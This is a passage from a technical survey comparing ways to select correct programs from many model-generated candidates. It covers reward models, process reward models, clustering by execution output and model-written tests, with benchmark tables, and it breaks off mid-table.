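The programs used to train the main reward model, AceCodeRM-7B, came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which generated 16 per question. Zeng and colleagues paired two programs only if the better one passed more than 80 percent of the tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that passed no tests, because many had failed through small syntax errors or missing packages. That gave about 300,000 pairs for Bradley-Terry training. Under these rules, a preferred program can still fail some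 tests, and the pairs include few programs that don't run.

The table shows averages of nine scores from HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, including harder versions of some of these benchmarks, with 64 candidates per task. The 32B column shows results for a larger version of the reward model.

| Generator | Random | Greedy | AceCodeRM-7B | AceCodeRM-32B | Oracle pass@64 | Headroom recovered (7B / 32B) |
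|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 60.3% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 40.9% | 49.3% | 49.8% | 72.3% | 36% / 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.0% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 59.2% | 78.9% | 24% / 29% |

The paper measures its main gains against greedy decoding, which is a stricter baseline than random choice. On the original HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 91.5 percent with one greedy program, slightly better than when either reward model chose from 64 programs.

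These results complicate the lesson from CodeRanker. AceCodeRM-7B was trained on Qwen's programs but recovered more of the headroom for Mistral and Llama, perhaps because weaker generators make mistakes that are easier to detect. Zeng and colleagues also built a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B, apparently trained on Llama's own programs. When it chose among 16 Llama candidates, average accuracy was 41.6 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for the version based on Qwen. The coding ability of a verifier's base model can evidently matter more than training the verifier on the generator's own programs.

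Zeng and colleagues don't compare AceCodeRM with selection by tests. AceCodeRM-7B recovered about a third of the headroom on both MBPP+ and HumanEval+. On the pools that Galanti and colleagues drew from a Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size, model-written tests recovered more than that on MBPP+ and less on HumanEval+. This comparison is rough, because the number of candidates and the temperatures differed, and it suggests at most that neither method wins everywhere. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) compares the two methods more directly. In it, tests written by the best language models beat the reward models on most measures. Tests from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picked the best program about as well as reward models on the HumanEval-based benchmark and better on the MBPP-based one. They were worse at ordering wrong programs, but that matters less for best-of-N selection.

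### CodeScaler: fewer but cleaner pairs

*CodeScaler* used far fewer pairs, 52,574, but took them from 24,000 problems whose tests had each passed a check against an official solution. The preferred program in each pair had to pass every test. The programs came from Qwen3-8B-Base while it was learning to code through reinforcement learning, so they ranged widely in quality. *CodeScaler* further trained Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, on these pairs.

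The strict rule improved selection only slightly. With eight candidates, it averaged 42.88 percent over four benchmarks, compared with 42.41 percent for a version that accepted programs with a pass rate above 70 percent.

CodeScaler also chose among programs from generators outside the Qwen family. On 239 easier CodeContests problems, choosing from eight candidates gave these results.

| Generator | Random | Skywork | AceCodeRM-7B | CodeScaler |
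|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 18.41% | 21.76% | 23.85% | 25.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.90% | 19.67% | 20.08% | 21.76% |

The gains over random choice are substantial for such small pools, but the lead over AceCodeRM is only three or four problems. The paper doesn't report oracle scores, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain was achieved. In a separate test on HumanEval problems in five languages, the gain over random choice ranged from 1.2 points for JavaScript to 8.0 for Java.

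The paper compares CodeScaler with selection by tests, using CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. It describes the two methods as comparable with eight candidates and eight tests per problem. The reported LiveCodeBench accuracies are 43.63 percent for CURE and 41.29 percent for CodeScaler, but they come from different comparisons, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the candidates were the same. These results show no clear advantage for CodeScaler over selection by tests.

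The paper's own figures also show that ranking accuracy can predict selected accuracy only loosely. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, contains pairs of answers that can differ subtly. The table compares accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs with average accuracy in best-of-8 selection.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, code pairs | Best-of-8 selection |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.9% | 40.48% |
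| CodeScaler-1.7B | 73.1% | 38.16% |
| Skywork, 8B | 73.6% | 41.17% |
| CodeScaler-4B | 76.3% | 39.82% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 76.9% | 44.15% |

AceCodeRM-7B had the lowest accuracy on pairs but selected better programs than the two smaller versions of CodeScaler. The differences in selection are small, and the 44.15 percent conflicts with the 42.88 percent reported elsewhere in the paper, apparently for the same model. Still, someone who chose between Skywork and CodeScaler-4B by their accuracy on pairs would probably have picked the one that selects worse programs.

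### Prompted and reasoning judges

A language model can also judge programs without special training. It is given a prompt with the task and one or more candidates, and it writes a verdict, sometimes after long reasoning. Unlike a reward model, it can explain its choice, but writing the reasoning takes much more computation than producing one number. The two judges that Hu tested as selectors fixed many failures but also discarded many correct programs.

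Developers can also train such judges by rewarding verdicts that match the test results. *Aletheia* (2026) tests code verifiers as best-of-N selectors and reports that the trends agree with accuracy on RM-Bench and on a benchmark of code preference pairs. This somewhat supports using pairs as a quick first check. It is consistent with the CodeScaler figures, since individual verifiers can rank differently on benchmarks that agree on broad trends.

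### Speed compared with running tests

Speed may be the best argument for a reward model, which reads each candidate once and doesn't need tests to be written or run. On 467 Codeforces problems, with eight candidates and eight tests, the reward model CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem, while CURE, which writes and runs tests, took 3.20. These times exclude writing the candidates. CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing the tests, so if the tests had already existed, CodeScaler would have been about 3.5 times as fast as CURE instead of 10 times.

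Large test suites can be slow to run, even when the tests already exist. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) compares the accuracy and speed of full test suites, partial test runs and outcome reward models on four benchmarks. The reward models were 8.60 times as fast as the full suites and 32.86 percent more accurate than majority voting. A reward model's running time depends on the length of the program, while a test can take very long if the task involves heavy computation.

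The two methods also work in sequence. A quick check, such as compiling each program or running a few tests, removes many bad candidates, and the reward model ranks the rest. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, filtering before ranking was 11.64 times as fast as running the full test suites and 8.26 percent less accurate. It was also faster than using the reward model alone, probably because the model had fewer programs to score. Saving a few seconds is rarely worth that loss of accuracy when a full suite already exists and there are only a handful of candidates. The loss is much easier to justify with hundreds of candidates per task or tests that take minutes to run.

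## Process reward models for code

A process reward model scores the steps or partial states on the way to a finished program, while an outcome reward model can score only the finished program. A selector can combine the process scores to rank finished programs, or a search can use them earlier to drop weak attempts and generate more tokens for better ones. Dropping attempts early saves more computation, but leaves unknown how they would have ended.

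### What counts as a step

A mathematical solution divides fairly naturally into steps, because a model usually writes one deduction after another, but code has no obvious equivalent. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) scores every line, to give a model more frequent feedback during reinforcement learning. But Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *FunPRM* that some programs then have hundreds of steps, and scoring them all takes a lot of computation.

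FunPRM treats each function as a step. It prompts the generator to put separate pieces of logic in separate functions, with the main function first and a short description at the top of each. In a program that finds the median of two sorted lists, the first step sets out a binary search, the second fetches the values on either side of a cut, and the third checks whether the cut is in the right place. Some solutions to hard problems had only one function, though, so their only step was the finished program.

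A step can also be part of the reasoning that comes before the code. In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) supervise this reasoning. According to *RM-RF* (2026), they collect pairs of thoughts and code and use the code's test results to label the thoughts. Zhang and colleagues object that CodePRM also takes execution results as input, so it can't score a partial program. For a coding agent, a model that works on a repository through repeated tool calls, a step is an action such as opening a file or running a test.

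Judging a step is harder in code than in mathematics. A reader can check "3x = 12, so x = 4" as soon as it appears, but a half-written program usually won't run. FunPRM's first step typically calls functions that the generator hasn't written yet, so that step's score is partly a guess about those functions.

Whether a line is a mistake can also depend on the lines after it. Suppose a version of `longest` handles the empty list and then sorts the strings by length. If it then returns the last string, it gives the wrong answer when strings tie for longest. But Python's sort keeps strings of equal length in their original order, so the program would be correct if it instead returned the first string that is as long as the last one.

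### Labelling partial programs

To train a process reward model, a developer needs a label for each partial program. The usual method has a generator complete the partial program K times and runs each result on the tests. The label for a partial program $s_t$ is the share that pass:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{completion } k \text{ of } s_t \text{ passes}].$$

Here is an invented example with eight completions at each point:

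| Partial version of `longest` | Completions that pass | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Header and description only | 3 | 0.375 |
| The same, plus a check for an empty list | 6 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a line that sorts by length | 1 | 0.125 |

The sorting line gets a low label because most completions return the last string. The label therefore estimates the chance of eventual success, not whether the code so far is correct. It also depends on the model that writes the completions, since a stronger model might finish the program correctly more often.

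With few completions, the labels are noisy. A partial program with a 10 percent chance of success gets a label of zero 43 percent of the time when K is 8. More completions reduce the noise but take more compute. Sampling eight completions after every line but the last of a 30-line program means generating and running 232 extra programs. If the same program has three functions and each function is a step, the number falls to 16.

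FunPRM uses the test results of finished programs to reduce the noise in the labels for partial programs. It adds an adjustable correction to each partial program's label, takes one training step on the corrected labels, and checks how well the updated model predicts the finished programs' results. It then changes the corrections to reduce the prediction error. Zhang and colleagues treat the finished programs' labels as clean, but weak tests would make those labels wrong too.

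*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) uses a teacher model to alter or rewrite individual lines, then gets its labels by compiling and running the altered programs, so it doesn't need completions of partial programs. These labels give direct evidence about particular lines, but are probably less useful for predicting how an unfinished program will turn out.

### Turning step scores into a ranking

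Best-of-N selection needs one number per program, so the selector has to combine the step scores. It can take the lowest score, multiply them all, use only the last, or take the mean. These rules can disagree, as three invented programs show:

| Program | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.29 | **0.90** | **0.78** |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | **0.70** | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
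| C | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.36** | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The minimum selects B, the product selects C, and the other two rules select A.

Using the minimum step score makes sense if one bad step ruins a program, but it gives A a low score even if the fourth step repaired the third. The product of the scores favours programs with few steps, much as summed log-probability favours short programs. It also counts the same evidence repeatedly if each score already estimates the chance of eventual success. Using only the last score, which rates the finished program, turns the process reward model into an outcome reward model. The mean can stay high despite one fatal step if the program has many easy steps. FunPRM uses the mean, and its published results don't show whether another rule would have selected better programs.

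### Comparisons with outcome reward models

Zhang and colleagues compared FunPRM with an outcome reward model built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each system selected one of eight candidate programs for each of 454 LiveCodeBench problems and 340 BigCodeBench problems.

| Generator | LiveCodeBench: single / outcome / FunPRM | BigCodeBench: single / outcome / FunPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.1 / 35.4 / 36.3 | 46.3 / 46.8 / 47.9 |
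| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 / 28.4 / 29.7 | 41.8 / 40.6 / 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 / 18.7 / 21.4 | 40.9 / 40.6 / 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9 / 18.0 / 19.6 | 36.3 / 39.0 / 39.7 |

FunPRM won all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. Skywork-PRM, an existing process reward model that treats each line as a step, beat the outcome model in only five of them.

It isn't clear that scoring steps produced FunPRM's lead. Its prompt also changes the programs, and the descriptions it requires may make them easier to judge. In a smaller test with OpenAI's o4-mini on 131 problems, FunPRM selected correct programs for 80.9 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for the outcome model, a difference of two problems. Removing the function prompt turned FunPRM into an outcome model that outputs a plus or minus sign, and accuracy was 80.1 percent, one problem fewer than the full system. Removing the label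 correction also reduced the number of problems solved by one.

All the systems chose from eight candidates, but FunPRM's training data took more compute to produce. It required many extra completions, while the outcome model learned only from finished programs. The comparison doesn't show which model would do better with the same training compute.

In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024) held the number of model calls constant instead. They proposed outcome-refining process supervision (ORPS), in which every step produces a complete program, so the system doesn't have to judge partial code that can't run. The system runs each program on tests the model wrote, asks the model to criticize the result, and combines the critique's score with measurements from the run. It then keeps the best attempts and revises them.

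For comparison, the team trained two process reward models to score lines of reasoning. One learned from 13,644 labels written by GPT-4o, and the other from 836 steps that the team checked by hand. The table shows accuracy on LBPP, a set of 162 difficult programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the generator.

| Method | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process model, GPT-4o labels | 44.4% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
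| Process model, human-checked labels | 40.7% | 38.3% | 42.0% |
| ORPS | 48.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |

A single attempt solved 40.1 percent, so a hundred calls guided by either trained model barely improved on that or did worse. But the training sets were small and the human checkers agreed only moderately with one another, so better process models might improve the results.

Much of ORPS's advantage came from running the code. In a separate test, removing execution lowered its accuracy from 59.9 to 43.8 percent. With trained reward models, accuracy was 37.0 percent when the models scored whole outcomes and 32.1 percent when they scored lines. This difference is direct evidence against line-level scoring, though it comes from one generator and one small benchmark.

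### Predicting an agent's result before it finishes

Coding agents have more to gain from early scores because one attempt can involve dozens of tool calls, and a wrong guess about the cause of a bug can shape every call after it. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) tries to predict whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. It distinguishes this from process reward models that score each action locally.

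In Contextual Early Reward (CER), a language model compares several unfinished attempts at the same task and writes a weighted list of criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug. A judge scores each attempt on every criterion, citing evidence from the actions so far, and CER takes the weighted average of the scores. It also retrieves lessons from earlier tasks where the judge had ranked attempts badly.

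CER pauses every 20 agent steps, scores eight continuations and extends the most promising ones. It discards any that score worse than the attempt they continue. When the step budget runs out, it lets the agent finish only the selected attempt.

Yao and colleagues tested CER on the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The baselines judged eight complete, independent attempts without running the hidden tests. The strongest baseline was a version of CER's approach that still wrote criteria for each task but used no retrieved lessons. Token counts are in millions per task.

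| Generator | Random | Best baseline (tokens) | First CER budget to beat it (tokens) | CER, 60 steps (tokens) | Oracle pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 63.4% (25.95) | 64.8%, 20 steps (3.96) | 67.6% (9.14) | 76.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 69.4% (5.38) | 70.2%, 40 steps (3.99) | 71.4% (5.01) | 78.6% |

At its best, CER beat the strongest baseline by 4.2 points with Nemotron and 2.0 with Qwen. It needed about 85 percent fewer tokens to overtake the baseline with Nemotron and 26 percent fewer with Qwen. These counts include the judge's tokens but not those used for collecting the earlier attempts and writing the lessons, which a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in advance.

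CER's gains may come partly from better candidates and not only from prediction, because it chooses among continuations of attempts it has already favoured, while the baselines choose among independent attempts. Many attempts had also finished by step 60. With Qwen, only 17 of the 500 tasks still had every attempt running.

The team therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where no attempt had finished by the cutoff. With Nemotron, CER beat the strongest baseline by about 2 points at all four cutoffs. With Qwen, it was 1.1 points behind after 20 steps and 2.1 points ahead after 40, when only 98 tasks remained. Yao and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these selection experiments because repeating them would have been too expensive.

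Individual predictions were also fairly weak in a related training experiment with a smaller model. When two attempts had different test results, the score after 40 steps ranked the better one higher 60.9 percent of the time. How well the method would work on unfamiliar projects is uncertain, because 51 to 60 percent of the lessons it retrieved in the selection experiments came from the same repository as the task.

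### When an early score removes every correct program

A search that discards partial programs can lose the beginning of a correct program, and no later verifier can recover it. In ordinary best-of-N selection, a correct program stays in the pool even if its score is wrong, so a better verifier could still find it. The risk in search grows with the number of rounds. If each round has an independent 5 percent chance of discarding every promising attempt, at least one survives ten rounds about 60 percent of the time and twenty rounds about 36 percent of the time.

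The clearest study of this problem tested mathematics, not code. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared repeated sampling with verifier-guided beam search. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators. Their verifiers were process reward models, which judged whether steps were correct, and value models, which estimated the chance of reaching the right answer. They measured oracle accuracy, so their results don't cover choosing a final answer from the candidates.

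On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model that produced one finished solution beat a single sample by more than 20 points. By 16 solutions, search had fallen behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On the hardest problems in MATH, it led by 2.5 points with one solution but trailed by 37.8 points with 32. Search fell behind even though it used more computation, generating eight partial solutions for each one it kept.

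To find the cause, the team completed each partial solution several times to see which could still lead to a correct answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches guided by a value model, there was at least one selection round in which the model had viable partial solutions to choose from but kept none. Most of these failures therefore came from the model's choices and not from a lack of good candidates.

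*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason, again from mathematics. Even wrong solutions contain many correct steps, so a model can learn from the training data to rate steps too highly. In one widely used dataset, 73.1 percent of steps were correct but only 14.2 percent of full solutions were. One process reward model trained by the Qwen team recognized 95 percent of correct steps but only 31 percent of incorrect ones. During search, a partial solution with a plausible mistake can then displace a correct one.

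Relying less on the verifier's scores can help. Yu, Li and Wang chose partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be kept. This raised the share of selection rounds that kept a usable solution by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result with the same verifier raised that share by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the verifier's scores were more reliable for finished solutions than for unfinished ones.

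There is little evidence of this failure in code. The process model trained on GPT-4o's labels became less accurate as its search grew from 20 to 100 calls, which is consistent with harmful pruning. But the accuracy figures don't show whether the search had discarded programs that could have become correct, and the model trained on human-checked labels showed no steady decline. CER extends several attempts at once, partly to keep its candidates varied, and its accuracy was roughly level between 60 and 80 steps. That is mildly reassuring about four rounds of pruning, but it is little evidence about much longer searches.

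## Selection by running the programs

Running a program shows what it does, while a score based on its text is only a prediction of that. Candidates 1 and 2 for `longest` both look like sensible Python, and a reader can tell them apart only by working out what each does with strings of equal length. When run on `['xx', 'yy']`, candidate 1 returns `'xx'` and candidate 2 returns `'yy'`.

To tell which of these outputs is correct, the selector must compare them with an expected output, which can come from the task's visible tests or from a model. Without one, selection relies on the assumption that the most common output is correct.

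### Filtering

The simplest method discards every program that fails some check. Compilation is a weak check. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, had eight language models write programs for industrial controllers, which read inputs and update outputs in a repeating cycle. Of the programs, 84.0 percent compiled, but only 72.1 percent gave the right outputs in every cycle. One task was to move each of four stored bits along one place. GPT-4o's program overwrote each bit before copying it, so all four took the same value. The program compiled, and its final outputs were right because a later reset hid the mistake.

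Visible tests catch some errors, but most tasks have only a few of them, so some wrong programs pass, and the tests can't distinguish between the programs that pass. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LiveCodeBench task where all ten candidates passed the visible tests. On other inputs, seven behaved alike and were correct, and the other three each behaved differently.

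### Clustering by output

A selector can run the remaining programs on extra inputs, group those whose outputs match on every input, and return a program from the largest group. This requires no expected outputs, and for a hard problem, inventing an input is much easier than working out the answer. The method relies on correct programs agreeing while wrong ones fail in different ways. It works less well when a task allows several correct outputs, because correct programs may then fall into different groups.

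Clustering can separate two programs only if they behave differently on at least one of the inputs, so Cho and colleagues search for inputs that reveal differences. Their method, SEP, first filters the programs on the visible tests. It then uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and uses a constraint solver to search for a value on which two programs differ. In the LiveCodeBench example, the solver found that two candidates differed on the list `[0, 0, -1]`. If the solver finds no such value within the time limit, SEP treats the programs as equivalent, so it can miss a rare difference.

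### CodeT: agreement between programs and tests

In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the generator write tests as well as programs. The prompt for a test contains the task description, a comment about checking the function, and the word `assert`, which the model completes with an input and an expected output. The team first removed any examples from the description so that the model couldn't copy them.

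CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. If a group contains the programs $S_x$ and they pass the tests $S_y$, its score is

$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|.$$

CodeT returns any program from the highest-scoring group. In an invented example for `longest`, programs A and B are correct, C returns the last string in a tie, and D crashes on an empty list. The third test is wrong because the task asks for the first string in a tie.

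| Program | `[]` gives `None` | `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']` gives `'ccc'` | `['xx', 'yy']` gives `'yy'` | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| D | fail | pass | fail | 1 × 1 = 1 |

A selector that only counted passed tests would return C. CodeT returns A or B, because their agreement outweighs the wrong test. But if the pool contained a second program with C's mistake, C and that program would together score 2 × 3 = 6, and CodeT would return one of them.

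CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance, and that the model's programs and tests are independent samples. With 100 samples per HumanEval task from a later Codex model, the CodeT paper reports that random choice solved 47.0 percent of tasks, clustering by output alone 55.1, CodeT 65.8 and the oracle 92.1. CodeT closed 42 percent of the gap between random choice and the oracle, and clustering closed 18 percent. Both methods used the same test inputs, so the model-written expected outputs helped even though some were presumably wrong. For CodeGen-16B, clustering alone did slightly worse than random choice on both HumanEval and MBPP, while CodeT gained about 7 points on each.

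CodeT achieved much less of the possible gain on harder problems. On CodeContests, with 1,000 samples per problem, it raised accuracy from 0.7 to 2.1 percent, while an oracle selector would have reached 13.9 percent.

### Thousands or millions of samples

The systems that drew the most samples were built for programming contests, which allow several submissions per problem. Their results therefore count a problem as solved if any submitted program succeeds, which is easier than having to return one correct program.

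DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early example, drew up to a million samples per problem and submitted at most ten (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Fewer than 1 percent of the samples passed the example tests in the problem statement; the largest model averaged 0.73 percent, or about 7,300 programs per million. The system ran the remaining programs on inputs from a separately trained model, grouped them by output, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

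Without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat as the number of samples grew, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand. With filtering, the largest model's solve rate on the validation problems rose from 16.9 percent at 1,000 samples to 31.8 percent at a million. Clustering raised those figures to 21.0 and 34.2 percent, still far below what perfect selection would achieve.

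*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar approach for o1-ioi, a version of the o1 reasoning model trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Each IOI problem consists of subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It also wrote programs to generate random inputs and others to check whether those inputs obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75 percent of the checkers accepted, then grouped the candidates that gave the same outputs on all 256.

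The system then scored each candidate with a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the visible tests. A group's score was the average score of its members, minus a penalty for each program the system had already submitted from that group. OpenAI tuned the weights on earlier IOI problems.

With the permitted 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points. It would have averaged 156 if those submissions had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. Selection therefore added 57 points, about 28 percent of what 10,000 submissions added over the same random baseline. On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi's rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 with a filter on the visible tests, and 2214 with the full method. The filter alone accounted for 70 percent of the improvement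 in rating.

OpenAI's next model, o3, did better without the hand-built clustering and scoring. An early version reached a Codeforces rating of 2724. A later version scored 395.64 on the 2024 IOI problems, submitting for each problem the 50 of 1,024 samples that had used the most computation. OpenAI says that o3 learned to do some checking itself, such as writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. Execution therefore still helped, but much of it happened while the model was writing each candidate. Because o3 was also a stronger model, the comparison doesn't show whether the hand-built method would have improved its results further.

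### What ranked the groups in GenCluster

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to gpt-oss-120b, a model with publicly available weights. Its method, GenCluster, used the model to write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI and grouped them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs. The program with the longest reasoning trace in each group then entered a tournament, with ten matches against randomly chosen rivals. In each match, a language model read both programs and picked the better one. The system submitted programs from the groups with the most wins.

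This scored 446.75 of 600 points within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, enough for a gold medal. The team also tried other ways of choosing submissions from the same programs.

| Selection method | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning trace, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Groups ranked by agreement with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
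| Tournament, random program represents each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, longest reasoning trace represents each group | 446.75 |

Choosing from the largest groups did no better than choosing at random. On hard subtasks, programs in the largest group may often share a mistake. Most of the gain came from having a model read the programs after execution had sorted them into groups. The team didn't report a tournament without groups, so the table doesn't show how much the grouping added. Choosing the samples with the longest reasoning traces, roughly what OpenAI did with o3, was worse than random choice here. The results come from only six problems, so small differences mean little.

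With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster scored 332.27. Larger pools raised its score but also widened the gap between that score and the score with unlimited submissions.

### Searching for inputs that separate programs

Random inputs often miss the unusual cases where a wrong program fails. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared random inputs with inputs from the benchmarks' own tests, keeping the expected outputs hidden. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting with 16 benchmark inputs selected far better programs than voting with 64 random ones.

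They therefore trained a model to look for useful inputs. It receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs code over several turns, and writes a small program that generates an input. During reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 if the two candidates gave different outputs on that input, 0 if they agreed, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules. To select a program, the system picks random pairs of candidates and asks the model for one input per pair, up to 512 inputs per problem.

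The candidates then vote. Let $v_{i,j}$ be the number of candidates that give the same output as candidate i on input j. With M inputs, candidate i's score is

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[v_{i,j} = \max_t v_{t,j}\Bigr],$$

the number of inputs on which it gives a most common output. This is more forgiving than clustering on all the outputs together, where a difference on one input puts two programs in separate groups.

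Training mattered more than model size. With 64 inputs and a 235-billion-parameter generator, the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier selected correct programs for 82.4 percent of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 79.5 percent for an untrained 235-billion-parameter verifier. However, training rewards the verifier for finding inputs on which programs disagree, regardless of which program is right. If most programs in the pool share an error, the wrong output will have the majority even on an input that exposes the error.

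In one case, the verifier found an input on which two programs returned 159 and 167, although both had passed the benchmark's tests. Ma and colleagues traced the 167 to a program that ignored one of the problem's rules. A model trained this way can therefore also help find gaps in hidden tests.

### When the tests share the generator's mistake

CodeT's independence assumption is doubtful because the same model generates both the programs and the tests from the same description. One misinterpretation can therefore produce both several programs like C and the wrong test that they pass.

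*Verification Trap* creates such a mistake deliberately. It adds a false statement to a task's description, such as a claim that the input list is sorted, but leaves the hidden tests unchanged. In a control condition, the added statement is true but irrelevant. The generator writes 64 programs, a model that sees the same description writes tests, and the selector returns the program that passes the largest share of those tests. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, first with the original description and then with the false statement.

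| Benchmark and model | Selected accuracy | Oracle pass@64 | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, 7B | 82.1% → 77.0% | 94.5% → 89.9% | 12.4 → 12.8 |
| HumanEval+, 32B | 85.8% → 72.0% | 90.5% → 84.0% | 4.7 → 12.0 |
| MBPP, 7B | 72.6% → 64.7% | 83.6% → 84.0% | 11.0 → 19.3 |
| MBPP, 32B | 74.7% → 68.7% | 78.7% → 78.7% | 4.0 → 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B | 75.7% → 71.3% | 88.5% → 86.0% | 12.8 → 14.7 |
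| LiveCodeBench, 32B | 86.4% → 80.3% | 91.2% → 88.4% | 4.8 → 8.2 |

Across all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, selected accuracy fell by 8.4 points and the oracle gap grew by 4.3, so about half of the loss came from worse selection and the rest from worse pools. On MBPP, the 7B and 32B pools contained correct programs about as often as before, but the selector chose one less often. The gap grew in every combination, although the increase was statistically significant in only four.

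The tests reflected the false statement. When the description stated that lists were sorted, the share of the 32B model's HumanEval+ tests that used an unsorted list fell from 40.6 to 21.8 percent. With the irrelevant statement, it was 41.8 percent. In one task, the selected program treated every number after the first even one as even. None of the model's tests contained a list that exposed this error, so the program outscored a correct one in the same pool.

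One experiment isolated the effect of the tests by keeping the candidate pools fixed and removing the false statement only from the test writer's prompt. This shrank the oracle gap by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the model that wrote the tests. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 without removing the statement barely helped. For the 7B model on HumanEval+, a separate check of the programs' robustness, which didn't rely on the false statement, raised selected accuracy from 77.0 to as much as 82.4 percent.

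This is good evidence that generated tests can share a generator's error, but weak evidence of how often they do. Real descriptions rarely contain a deliberately false statement, and a programmer who is told that a list is sorted may reasonably rely on it. Some programs that failed the hidden tests may therefore have been correct for the altered description. Even with the false statement, selection beat the first sample in all 11 combinations.

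Tests written separately from the programs may still share their errors, because both start from the same description. The controller study by Chen, Hu and colleagues used tests written in a separate context, and the share of correct programs rose from 74.6 to 83.3 percent. That gain also includes the effect of repairing programs that didn't compile. Using more than five candidates brought no further improvement.

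### Execution and text-only scores on the same programs

Two of these studies compared selecting programs by running them with selecting from the text alone, using the same candidate pools. Ma and colleagues used a general-purpose Skywork reward model as their text-only selector. Their results with 64 candidates from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model follow.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Reward model | CodeT | Voting, random inputs | Voting, trained verifier |
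|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 61.9% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 13.6% | 21.3% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 32.8% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

With the larger generator included, the reward model changed accuracy by −5.3 to +1.8 points, while CodeT raised it by 3.2 to 7.2 and the trained verifier by 6.0 to 13.2. Going from 8 to 64 candidates lowered the reward model's accuracy in eight of ten cases and raised the trained verifier's in all ten. The methods that generated tests or inputs could each produce up to 512 per problem, but the trained verifier runs code over several turns to produce each input, so its selection probably takes more compute.

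Cho and colleagues compared three text-only selectors with CodeT, SEP and SRank. SRank, developed by To and colleagues, ranks groups of programs by their behaviour on generated tests. The results in the table are averages over seven generators, with ten candidates per task.

| Selector | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.4% | 56.5% | 0% / 0% |
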